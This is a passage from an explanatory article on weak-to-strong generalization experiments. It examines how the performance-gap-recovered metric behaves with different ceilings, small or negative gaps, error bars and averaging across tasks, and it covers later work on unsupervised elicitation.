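A paper could report that this student recovered four fifths of the gap or two fifths of it, depending on which ceiling it used. The highest ceiling is the best estimate of what the model can do, but a better training method might raise it again. If the ceiling rose to 86%, the student's PGR would be 33%.

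The ceiling could also be too high, because correct labels can teach a model things it did not know. This seems most likely in chess, where the models' pretraining data contained moves that people had played, but the puzzles are labeled with the best moves. Training on 50,000 of these labels may well make a model a better player. We should not expect a student with a poor supervisor to reach that ceiling by elicitation alone, so its PGR would be too low.

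Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt instead of finetuning the model, and for the largest models this was competitive with finetuning on many of the seven language tasks they tried. Five examples can't teach much, so the models probably already had most of the ability they showed after finetuning on those tasks.

### Raising the ceiling for reward models

After the poor results in reward modeling, Burns and colleagues added a step called generative finetuning. Before training the student to predict preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and of both good and bad responses, without telling it which responses people had preferred. They wanted to make the subject matter more prominent in the model's internal representations, so that weak labels could bring it out more easily.

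The extra step helped both the student and models trained on correct preferences, so Burns and colleagues also applied it to the ceiling model. Otherwise, part of the rise in PGR would have come from better preparation unrelated to the weak labels.

In an invented example, the supervisor scores 62%, the student 62.8% and the ceiling model 70%, so PGR is 10%. After generative finetuning, the student scores 64.2% and the ceiling model 72%. PGR would be 27.5% with the old ceiling, but correcting for the new ceiling lowers it to 22%. In the real experiment, generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points even with the higher ceiling.

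The weak supervisors in this comparison did not receive the extra step, so the floor did not change. In a second version they did receive it, and PGR still improved. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses in the data, so the text may have contained useful information that a real weak supervisor could not supply.

Preparing the student and the ceiling model identically is the right choice for measuring how much bad labels reduce performance, but not always for measuring how much ability remains unused. On ImageNet, the students and the ceiling models were all linear probes. This makes the comparison fair, but finetuning on correct labels might well have shown that the strong models could do better than 63.7% and 74.9%.

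### The untrained strong model as a missing floor

PGR leaves out the score that the strong model gets without weak supervision, so it doesn't show whether that supervision made the model worse. In the chess experiments, the models' pretraining data included many games, all by players rated at least 1800, so the models could often find a good move simply by continuing the game. Burns and colleagues found that some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model before it was trained on the weak labels.

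PGR can be positive even when training on the weak labels makes the strong model worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the untrained strong model 50%, the student 40% and the ceiling model 80%. The student's PGR is 33%, which looks like partial success. With the untrained model as the floor, the score is −33%, because the student does ten percentage points worse than the untrained model. Burns and colleagues show this comparison in an appendix, but not in the PGR charts in the main text.

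On the language tasks, the untrained model did poorly at most sizes but much better at the largest ones. For the largest students, a prompt with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor worked about as well as plain finetuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either. A good prompt might therefore have achieved much of the largest students' PGR.

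Burns and colleagues had a reason not to give prompting too much weight, because the internet contains many questions like those in the datasets. The models may have seen similar tasks during pretraining, which the researchers conjecture helps prompting more than finetuning. Prompts might not bring out abilities in future models that nobody has written about. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this concern because DINO models have never seen category names, so nobody can prompt them to classify a photograph. The students still recovered 41.5% and 57.8% of the gap.

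Still, anyone deciding whether to use weak supervision needs to know what they could get without it. Later work has made this floor much higher on some tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model without outside labels. On a task where pretrained models far outperform people, the method reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while estimated human accuracy was 60%. If human accuracy is the floor, this is a PGR of about 100% without a supervisor, so a high PGR on such a task would not show that the supervisor's labels helped.

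Labels matter more when the model cannot guess what the supervisor wants. In one test from the same paper, the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun, but the model is told only to pick the better poem. The test was designed to make the method fail, and it did. A weak supervisor who likes poems about the sun would have useful information even for a model that knows far more about poetry.

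Training on a few correct labels is another alternative to weak supervision, and the second ratio in *Discrepancies are Virtue* uses it as the reference. This comparison would be unfair to Burns and colleagues, because their weak supervisor represents a person facing a task with no correct labels. But the comparison matters for anyone who wants to use the method today, when some correct labels are usually available.

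### Early stopping and held-out tests

Researchers can also raise PGR without changing either reference by using the correct labels to make decisions during training. Strong students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the decline could begin well before the student finished its first pass through the training data.

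Burns and colleagues measured how much PGR improved when they stopped training at the point where the student scored best against the correct test labels. In reward modeling, the gain was around 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it was 15 points compared with the end of training, and 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. Combining this early stopping with generative finetuning brought PGR in reward modeling to about 30–40%.

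"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls using correct labels to choose when to stop training cheating and does not count it as a valid method, since a real supervisor would not have those labels. The best scores found this way may also be slightly too high, because picking the highest of many noisy test results favors lucky ones. The main language results used the weak labels to decide when to stop, and the chess and reward-modeling runs had a fixed length.

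For large gaps between student and supervisor, choosing the stopping point with correct labels rather than weak ones added about 15 points of PGR to plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Some of the confidence loss's advantage therefore seems to come from preventing the late decline. Later research has studied overfitting to weak labels directly. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a method that trains in two stages and filters the weak labels. The method improved results for every pair of models tested.

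The same problem can arise less obviously while researchers develop a method. Burns and colleagues checked results against correct labels many times while developing theirs, which could have led them to keep techniques that happened to suit their test questions. To guard against this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of the process. According to the appendix, they tuned their methods' settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. The nearly 80% for the largest student therefore comes from a model they had not used for tuning, although the median still includes the eight tuning datasets.

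### When the supervisor's errors are easy to copy

A floor measures how often the supervisor is wrong but not what kind of mistakes it makes. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by adding a sentence to every prompt on the language tasks that told the student whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could then match the weak labels perfectly by reading them from the prompt.

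PGR almost vanished, averaging 0.2% with plain training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Results with the confidence loss varied widely between tasks, and it still helped noticeably on several. The supervisor's accuracy had not changed, so PGR fell because the student could easily copy the supervisor's errors.

The researchers also varied the errors in a simpler experiment, using linear probes on science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could imitate it exactly and gained little over it. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they tend to cancel out over many examples.

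The results may not apply to human supervisors, because a strong model may copy a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. This is a serious problem. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, which suggests that small models' errors are hard for large models to copy. But language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and a very capable one might be able to predict a person's mistakes in detail. Training it on human labels could then teach it to repeat those mistakes. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main differences between their set-up and the real problem, and say it may make their results look better than they should.

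### Which headline claims hold up

The paper's first claim is that strong students consistently outperform their weak supervisors. Testing this claim requires no ceiling, only a comparison of the student's score with a floor, which here is the supervisor's score. The claim holds in almost every setting the paper tested. If the floor is instead the untrained model's score, some of the chess students do not exceed it.

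The advantage of the confidence loss over plain training is also fairly secure. On a single dataset, both methods have the same supervisor and ceiling, so the ceiling cancels out of the ratio between their scores. If one student recovers 80% and the other 25%, the first has gained 3.2 times as much over the supervisor, whatever the ceiling is. This does not hold exactly for a median over 22 datasets, but a different ceiling is unlikely to erase such a large difference. Unbalanced data might erase it, since the confidence loss relies partly on the equal numbers of yes and no answers.

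The figure of nearly 80% is less secure, because it would fall to 64% if a better way of training on correct labels widened the gap by a quarter. In the public announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities", a much broader claim than a median over yes-or-no questions. They also put the student's typical performance on the language tasks somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That comparison does not depend on GPT-4's ceiling, and it makes the result sound more modest, since the student trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor was still at least a model generation behind GPT-4.

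Plain training would still fall well short of the ceiling under most other choices of reference. A higher ceiling would increase the shortfall, and a lower one would raise reward modeling's score from 10% to 50% only if it cut the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling to a fifth of its size. But the result may be specific to OpenAI's models and data, since the weakly trained reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* did reach their ceiling on data from the training source.

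In 2023, Burns and colleagues took the shortfall as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. Their 2024 version changed "will likely" to "may", which fits the evidence better. In the experiments, weak labels from small models left much of GPT-4's ability unused, but how much human labels would leave unused depends on how easily a stronger model could copy human mistakes.

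## Weak-to-strong tests on small open models: gaps near zero or below it

OpenAI used a private family of models in which most supervisors were far less capable than their students. Other researchers have mostly repeated the experiments with open models, usually small ones. Two small models are often close in ability, so the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is narrow, which makes performance gap recovered (PGR) unstable. Sometimes the gap is negative because the supposedly weak model performs better.

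### A supervisor that beats the ceiling

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested two ways of dealing with unreliable weak labels. They asked the supervisor each question several times, rewording it or reordering the answer options, and treated consistent answers as more reliable. One method keeps only the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. The other keeps all the questions but gives frequent answers more weight in training.

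In one of their four model pairs, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, which is only slightly larger. The tests were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), MMLU, part of the ETHICS dataset (judging whether someone acted acceptably) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

| | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (Mistral-7B) | 89.4% | 57.9% | 89.4% | 11.6% |
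| Student, plain training | 86.6% | 58.8% | 66.9% | 9.2% |
| Student, filtered labels | 90.0% | 60.3% | 85.9% | 10.5% |
| Student, reweighted labels | 89.9% | 59.7% | 84.1% | 12.4% |
| Ceiling (Llama3-8B, correct labels) | 89.1% | 60.9% | 86.5% | 12.6% |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | −0.3 points | 3.0 points | −2.9 points | 1.0 point |

Guo and Yang marked PGR as invalid on HellaSwag and ETHICS, where the supervisor outscored the ceiling. Using the formula there would reverse the ranking, because dividing by a negative gap gives positive scores to students that did worse than the supervisor. The most accurate model in the HellaSwag column, the student trained on filtered labels, would get −2.0, while the least accurate, the plainly trained student, would get 9.3.

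The HellaSwag result may be due to chance. The supervisor led by about 15 questions out of 5,000, and another sample of questions could easily have reversed the order. On ETHICS the lead was almost three points, so either Mistral-7B was better at the task or training failed to bring out Llama3-8B's full ability. Guo and Yang used the same learning rate and other settings for every model, and these may not have suited Llama3-8B.

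*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical example of training that fails in this way. In its simplified problem, a model must find one hidden direction among very many. A strong model that starts from random values has almost no information about that direction, and noise in the training examples overwhelms the little it has. It learns almost nothing even when every label is correct, while the weak supervisor is already partly aligned with the hidden direction. The result concerns models without pretraining, so it does not explain Llama3-8B's score, but it shows that correct labels alone do not guarantee a usable ceiling.

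### Gaps of a point or less

On GSM8K the gap was positive but only one percentage point, or about 13 of the test's 1,319 questions. Getting six or seven more questions right therefore raises PGR by 0.5. The students' PGRs ranged from −2.43 to 0.85, although their accuracies were all between 9.2% and 12.4%.

Students with nearly identical PGRs can also fall short of their supervisors by very different amounts. When Llama2-7B supervised Llama3-8B on ETHICS, plain training gave a PGR of −2.44, compared with −2.43 on GSM8K. The ETHICS student was 18.5 points less accurate than its supervisor, while the GSM8K student was only 2.4 points less accurate.

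The GSM8K gap was probably narrow partly because the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the models could not work through the problem first. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B on worked solutions, and it solved 59.5% of the same test, compared with 11.6% for Guo and Yang's version. A small gap can therefore come from poor elicitation of both models as well as from similar ability.

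Yang and colleagues used the much larger Llama2-70b as their student, which left wider gaps, but they still found PGR hard to interpret. In the first stage of their method, the student trains mainly on questions where the supervisor's answer matches one the student produced itself. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student scored 63.8% on GSM8K, compared with the supervisor's 33.8%, for a PGR of 79%. With Mistral-7b, the student scored 68.4% and the supervisor 59.5%, for a PGR of 71%. Mistral-7b was the better supervisor and produced the better student, but the PGR was lower. They wrote that differences in PGR across weak models "do not provide meaningful insights", and reported accuracy in the main text instead.

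Their lowest PGR, −26%, came from plain training on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Gemma-2b as supervisor. Of the 500 test problems, the student solved eight fewer than its supervisor, and the ceiling model solved 31 more than the supervisor.

An even smaller gap appears in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, where Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe responses, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%, a difference of one test pair out of 1,222. A student that beat the supervisor by 1.23 points had a PGR of 1,537.5%, and one that beat it by 3.36 points had a PGR of about 4,200%. The paper covers six datasets with each of two model families. In four of these twelve settings, the gap was under one point, and PGRs went as low as about −1,600%.

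A reader who sees only the PGR cannot recognize such cases. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a PGR above 100% for GPT-2-medium supervising GPT-2-large, the next model up in the same family, and concludes that the "ambitious aim" of weak-to-strong training is achievable. For such a close pair, a lead of a few questions might produce that figure.

### EleutherAI's replication on 25 datasets

EleutherAI chose a pair further apart, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It used the 22 language datasets from OpenAI's experiments, counted one of them twice (science questions with and without supporting text), and added two more. It calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because ROC AUC and accuracy are different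 scales, these PGRs are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

On four datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was therefore less than 0.001, and EleutherAI dropped these datasets from its other results. The student beat its supervisor on each of the remaining 21 datasets.

The evidence for the confidence loss, OpenAI's most successful technique, was weak. The technique beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two one-sided tests for an improvement gave weaker results. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its variability, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. Counting wins alone would make the result look stronger, since 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time if the methods were equally good. The other two tests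 account for the size of the differences, so the technique probably lost by large margins on the few datasets where it did worse, compared with the margins of its wins.

This is consistent with OpenAI's findings, because the confidence loss helped mainly with much larger students. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on OpenAI's chart and found little effect there either.

EleutherAI also trained probes on the strong model's internal activations. These often did badly, and EleutherAI acknowledges that one chart leaves out some extremely low PGRs, so readers can't see how badly the probes failed on some datasets. To compare probe settings, EleutherAI plotted the difference in ROC AUC between the probe and the weak labels, which stays readable when the gap is small.

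### How uncertain a single PGR is

Write *s* for the student's score, *c* for the ceiling and *w* for the weak supervisor's score, so that r = (s − w) / (c − w). The derivatives of r show how much a small error in each score changes it:

∂r/∂s = 1 / (c − w)

∂r/∂c = −(s − w) / (c − w)² = −r / (c − w)

∂r/∂w = (s − c) / (c − w)² = −(1 − r) / (c − w)

If the errors in the three scores are small and independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its derivative:

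Var(r) ≈ [σs² + r²σc² + (1 − r)²σw²] / (c − w)²

The student's variance, σs², always has a weight of 1. The weight on the ceiling's variance, σc², rises from 0 when the student only matches its supervisor (r = 0) to 1 when it reaches the ceiling (r = 1). The weight on the supervisor's variance, σw², falls from 1 to 0 over the same range. Because the formula divides by the squared gap, halving the gap doubles the standard error (the square root of the variance).

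An accuracy of p measured on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90% on a test as long as GSM8K. Then r is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.05. For Guo and Yang's best GSM8K student, which has a PGR of 0.85, the formula gives a standard error of 1.2.

Even 1.2 is only a rough indication, because the formula assumes that the gap is several times larger than its standard error. Here the gap is 1.0 point and its standard error is about 1.3, so the true gap could be zero or negative. r divides by the gap, so it has no sensible error bar if the gap may be zero.

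Even when the gap is wider, a small test set can make PGR imprecise. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* tested one set of models on 500 competition math problems and then on 5,000. PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99, so the student went from above the ceiling to just below it. The formula gives a standard error of 0.34 for the 500-problem test and 0.07 for the 5,000-problem test.

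Most of the drop in PGR comes from the student's accuracy, which fell from 21.2% to 20.0%, and the ceiling, which rose from 19.6% to 20.1%. The paper attributes the drop to the supervisor's score, which fell from 11.4% to 9.3%. But when r is close to 1, the supervisor's score has little effect on PGR, and this change alone would have lowered PGR only to 1.16.

The assumption of independent errors is usually wrong because all three models answer the same questions. If a test contains many easy questions, all three scores rise together. When they rise by the same amount, r does not change, but the formula still treats the rise as three separate errors. If the three scores have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of r is half what the formula gives.

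A bootstrap over the shared questions avoids this problem. The researcher draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, to make a sample as large as the original, then scores all three models on it and recalculates r. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values gives an interval for r that reflects how often the models succeed and fail on the same questions. If the gap is zero or negative in many of the repetitions, the researcher should report the gain in points instead of r.

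### Averaging over tasks

One unstable ratio can dominate an average. Suppose a method is tested on three invented tasks:

| Task | Gap | Points recovered | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2.00 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

The mean PGR is −0.30, which suggests that weak supervision did harm overall. The median is 0.50. The pooled ratio, which divides all the points recovered by the sum of the gaps, is 14/31, or 0.45. The next table shows what happens if the student gains one point on task B instead of losing two, and what happens without task B:

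| | Mean | Median | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Student gains 1 point on task B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Task B excluded | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A three-point change in accuracy on one task moves the mean by 1.0 and the other two averages by only 0.1. The median, which OpenAI used for its language tasks, is a reasonable defense against a few extreme values. But it would still be 0.50 if the student had lost 40 points on task B, so it can hide a large loss. It also fails if half the tasks have tiny gaps, because the middle value may then be noise.

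The pooled ratio weights each task in proportion to its gap, so Task B counts for little. But pooling makes a point of accuracy count the same on every task, and researchers normalize scores because they doubt that it should. Pooling also breaks down when positive and negative gaps cancel. Guo and Yang's four gaps for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B add up to only 0.8 points, and the plainly trained students lost 26.8 points in total, so the pooled ratio would be −33.5.

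Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained one student on labels from five weak models, calculated its PGR against each, and reported the mean. On slot filling (picking out details such as a restaurant's name from a request), their Bayesian method had a mean PGR of 0.67. The same student's PGR against the best of the five supervisors was 0.60, which is the more useful figure for deciding whether the student improved on the best supervision available.

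### Whether to exclude tasks with small gaps

The argument for excluding a dataset is that when the supervisor does as well as the ceiling model, there is no gap to recover, and the ratio mostly measures noise. EleutherAI's four datasets are clear examples, since even the weakest model was nearly perfect on them.

Guo and Yang's ETHICS result is a strong argument against averaging only the valid PGRs. The accuracy column shows that plain training produced a student 22.5 points worse than its supervisor, the largest loss for that pair of models. The ratio is meaningless in this case and the PGR column contains only a dash, so the average would leave out the worst failure.

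Researchers may also want to study close pairs. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements in alignment when the two models were closer in size, for example when both had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and 7 billion. Excluding every close pair could remove the evidence for such a finding.

Researchers could also choose the cutoff after seeing which tasks hurt their method. They can avoid this by fixing the rule in advance and basing it only on the supervisor's and ceiling's scores, not the student's. A cutoff of several standard errors of the gap makes more sense than a fixed number of points, because a two-point gap is easy to distinguish from noise with 50,000 questions but not with 500. Chance can still push a gap over the cutoff, so it is safer to choose the tasks with one set of questions and calculate PGR on another.

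*ReCAPA* (2026), a paper about AI agents whose early mistakes cause later ones, discusses a different ratio with a similar weakness. It recommends either excluding cases where the denominator is very small or adding a small constant to it. The constant works there because the denominator is a probability and cannot be negative. PGR's denominator is a gap that can be negative, so adding a constant could make it zero, as adding 0.3 points would for Guo and Yang's HellaSwag gap of −0.3.

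Recent weak-to-strong papers often report all their results. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* includes its small-gap results, warns beneath the table that PGR can become extreme, and gives the gain in points beside it. Its overall comparison of methods uses measures in points and omits PGR. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) kept several negative PGRs on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They were right to keep them because the gap was 25 points, so the lowest PGR, −16%, reflects a loss of almost four points.

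### Repeated training runs and error bars

A bootstrap over questions treats the trained models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. Retraining with a different random seed changes things like the order of the examples, which gives different scores. A longer test does not reduce this variation.

Cui and colleagues trained each student three times. On slot filling with OPT-1.3B as the supervisor, the mean PGR was −0.066, with a standard deviation of 0.715. That spread is large because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the student's score had a standard deviation of 0.059. Dividing 0.059 by 0.083 gives 0.71, so the reported standard deviation appears to include only the student's variation, the first term of the variance formula. At a PGR of 0.67, the mean for their Bayesian method with five supervisors, variance in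 the ceiling would add almost half as much as the same variance in the student's score.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) varied the supervisor when it repeated OpenAI's image experiment. It used five versions of AlexNet, each with a final layer trained from a different seed, and reported the mean and standard deviation of PGR across them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) also used five runs, to test whether its students' improvement over other methods was statistically significant.

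*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports standard deviations over three seeds for the accuracies but not for PGR. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap is 0.08 points, the standard deviation is 0.48 points for the supervisor and 0.42 for the ceiling. If the two vary independently, the standard error of the gap is about 0.37 points, more than four times the gap, so another three runs could well have put the supervisor ahead.

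Lang and colleagues report PGR to two decimal places without error bars. When a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one on science questions, their method recovered 70.83% of the gap and the best competing method recovered 60.42%. The two methods differed in accuracy by one percentage point, or ten questions on the standard 1,000-question test.

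## Student models that score above the ceiling

Students sometimes score above the ceiling even when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is much wider than a point. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B Base on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The supervisor solved 11.4% of the test problems, the ceiling model 19.6% and the best student 21.8%, so the best student's performance gap recovered (PGR) was 127%.

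The researchers trained the students in two stages. In the first, the supervisor generated ten solutions to each training problem, and its most frequent final answer became the label. The supervisor's confidence was the share of the ten solutions that reached this answer. The researchers discarded problems below a confidence threshold and trained the strong model on the rest. A higher threshold made the labels more accurate but removed hard and unusual problems. As the threshold rose, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

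In the second stage, the student, which is now better than its supervisor, answers the discarded problems. The researchers add only its confident answers to the first-stage data, then train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

### Eleven problems out of 500

The best student solved 109 of the test's 500 problems and the ceiling model solved 98, a lead of 2.2 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of this lead would be about 2.6 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same problems. Only problems that exactly one model solved affect the lead, and the standard error, counted in problems, is roughly the square root of their number. The 11-problem lead would be at least twice its standard error only if there were about 30 such problems or fewer, and two independent models with these scores would have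 about 164.

The 21.8% is also the highest score among 20 combinations of thresholds, all tested on the same 500 problems, so it is more likely to be high by chance. Seven of the 20 students beat the ceiling model, one tied with it and 12 did worse.

The researchers retested 13 of the students on the full test set of 5,000 problems, which includes the 500 in the smaller test. Seven had beaten the ceiling model on the smaller test, but only three did on the full set. The student that had scored 21.8% on the smaller test scored 20.9% on the full set, compared with 20.1% for the ceiling model, and its PGR fell to 107%. On the 4,500 problems not in the smaller test, the scores work out at 20.8% for the student and 20.2% for the ceiling model, and the standard error of the difference is up to about 0.85 points. The student may therefore have only matched the ceiling model, which would still be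 a good result with a supervisor that solved 9.3% of the full set.

The paper reports PGRs of about 121% for Llama 3 70B, supervised by Llama 3 8B Instruct, on both MATH and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The student beat the ceiling by 2.0 points on MATH and 1.1 on GSM8K, and both leads are again smaller than their standard errors if the errors are independent. In the paper's other main experiment, with the DeepSeek models on GSM8K, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 27 points, and the best two-stage student recovered 90% of it.

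### Telling the explanations apart

Chance is only one way to get above 1. Each of the other explanations would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Choose the student on one set of questions, test it on another, and retrain both models several times |
| Undertuned ceiling | Tune the training on correct labels as thoroughly as the student's training |
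| Better method or data for the student | Train the ceiling model with the same method on the same questions, using correct solutions |
| Wrong gold labels | Have experts recheck the questions on which the student and the gold labels disagree |
| Knowledge from the supervisor | Find out whether the supervisor is right on the questions that only the student gets right |

In the DeepSeek experiment, the training data are a plausible reason the student scored above the ceiling. The supervisor was a chat model that DeepSeek had already trained to answer questions, while the strong model had only been pretrained. By imitating the chat model's solutions, the student could benefit indirectly from training that the ceiling model never received.

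In mathematics, the ceiling depends heavily on the form of the training solutions, not just on whether their answers are correct. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the GSM8K solutions and kept only the correct answers, a ceiling model's score fell from 80.4% to 30.9%. The student fell from 75.2% to 13.6%, below its supervisor. A fairer ceiling for the two-stage method would come from training the strong model on the chat model's own solutions, after removing those with wrong answers. OpenAI made a similar correction for reward models when it gave the ceiling model the same extra training step as the student.

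*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a more general reason why correct labels may be a poor ceiling. It argues that fitting them exactly leads to overfitting, because a language model can do so in so many ways. Some methods that use no labels instead search for a set of answers that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model. This limits overfitting, so these methods can match training on correct labels.

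### Knowledge that only the supervisor has

A small model may know things that a larger one does not. To study this, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of how similar two models' answers are:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the correct answers the same average probabilities as these two. κ is itself a normalized score, with chance agreement as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling. Suppose both models give the correct answer to yes-or-no questions an average probability of 90%. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If observed agreement is 0.91, κ is 0.50,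 because 0.91 is halfway between 0.82 and 1.

The researchers paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and tested all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Students gained more from training when they had been less similar to their supervisors beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85. Some of this correlation is expected, since a student that starts close to guessing will disagree with a trained supervisor and also has the most to gain. The correlation was −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. That is still unlikely to be chance, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

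The paper's revised ceiling of 89.2% is the share of questions that either the supervisor or the strong model trained on correct labels gets right. A student could reach it only by knowing which one to trust whenever they disagreed. Lucky guesses by the supervisor also raise the ceiling. A supervisor that flipped a coin would be right on half of the 13.7% of questions that the strong model missed, which would raise the ceiling by almost 7 points. The real supervisors raised it by only 2.9 points because they tended to make the same mistakes as the strong model.

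Knowledge from the supervisor did not put these students above the ordinary ceiling. The averages imply that only the supervisor was right on about 3% of questions, and only the ceiling model, the strong model trained on correct labels, was right on about 10%. Students answered 42.2% of the first group correctly and 71.9% of the second. Relative to the ceiling model, they therefore gained roughly 1.2 points on the first group and lost 2.8 on the second.

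This source of improvement may also shrink. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### Human labels as the ceiling

The labels that developers train on usually come from people, and people make mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, compares three sources of labels: gold labels, ordinary human labels and the model's own. The model's own labels come from an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels with a high value of

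U = α · P − I

P measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives the labels. I counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one math problem correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm labels or relabels one example, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels, or put as many of them in its prompt as will fit.

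They tested the method on judging solutions to GSM8K problems, recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy that Llama models reached with each source of labels:

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
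| None (untrained model) | 48% | 60% | 50% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary human labels | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| The model itself (ICM) | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |

According to the paper, ICM matches gold labels, and its results were within about a point of theirs on all three tasks with both scores. On GSM8K, ICM recovered 0.96 of the gap between the untrained model and gold labels, but only 0.63 of the gap between training on GPT-4o's labels and gold labels. On TruthfulQA, the two figures are 0.97 and 0.89.

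On Alpaca, ICM beat ordinary human labels. With the untrained model as the floor and human labels as the ceiling, its normalized score is 1.16. This could be because each training label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, so the ceiling model learned from less reliable labels than the ones used to grade it. For the blog posts, human labels would make an even worse ceiling, since people are much less accurate than the models at this task.

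Whether ICM scored above the ceiling also depended on how many human labels were used to set it. The researchers trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet. The one trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs of responses did 6% better on average than one trained on 512 human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. But a reward model trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the ICM one. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult test sets, where it reached 66% accuracy while most of the reward models were close to chance.

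The researchers also used the two kinds of reward model to train chat assistants. The assistants scored about the same on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on math and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded them, so the comparison also depends on how good that grader was.

### Later tests of training without labels

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simpler methods with gold labels on the same datasets. One method, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples, puts those labels in the prompt, and repeats. According to Canavan and colleagues, it produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Results close to gold labels on these tasks may therefore be due more to the tasks and the pretrained models than to ICM's elaborate search.

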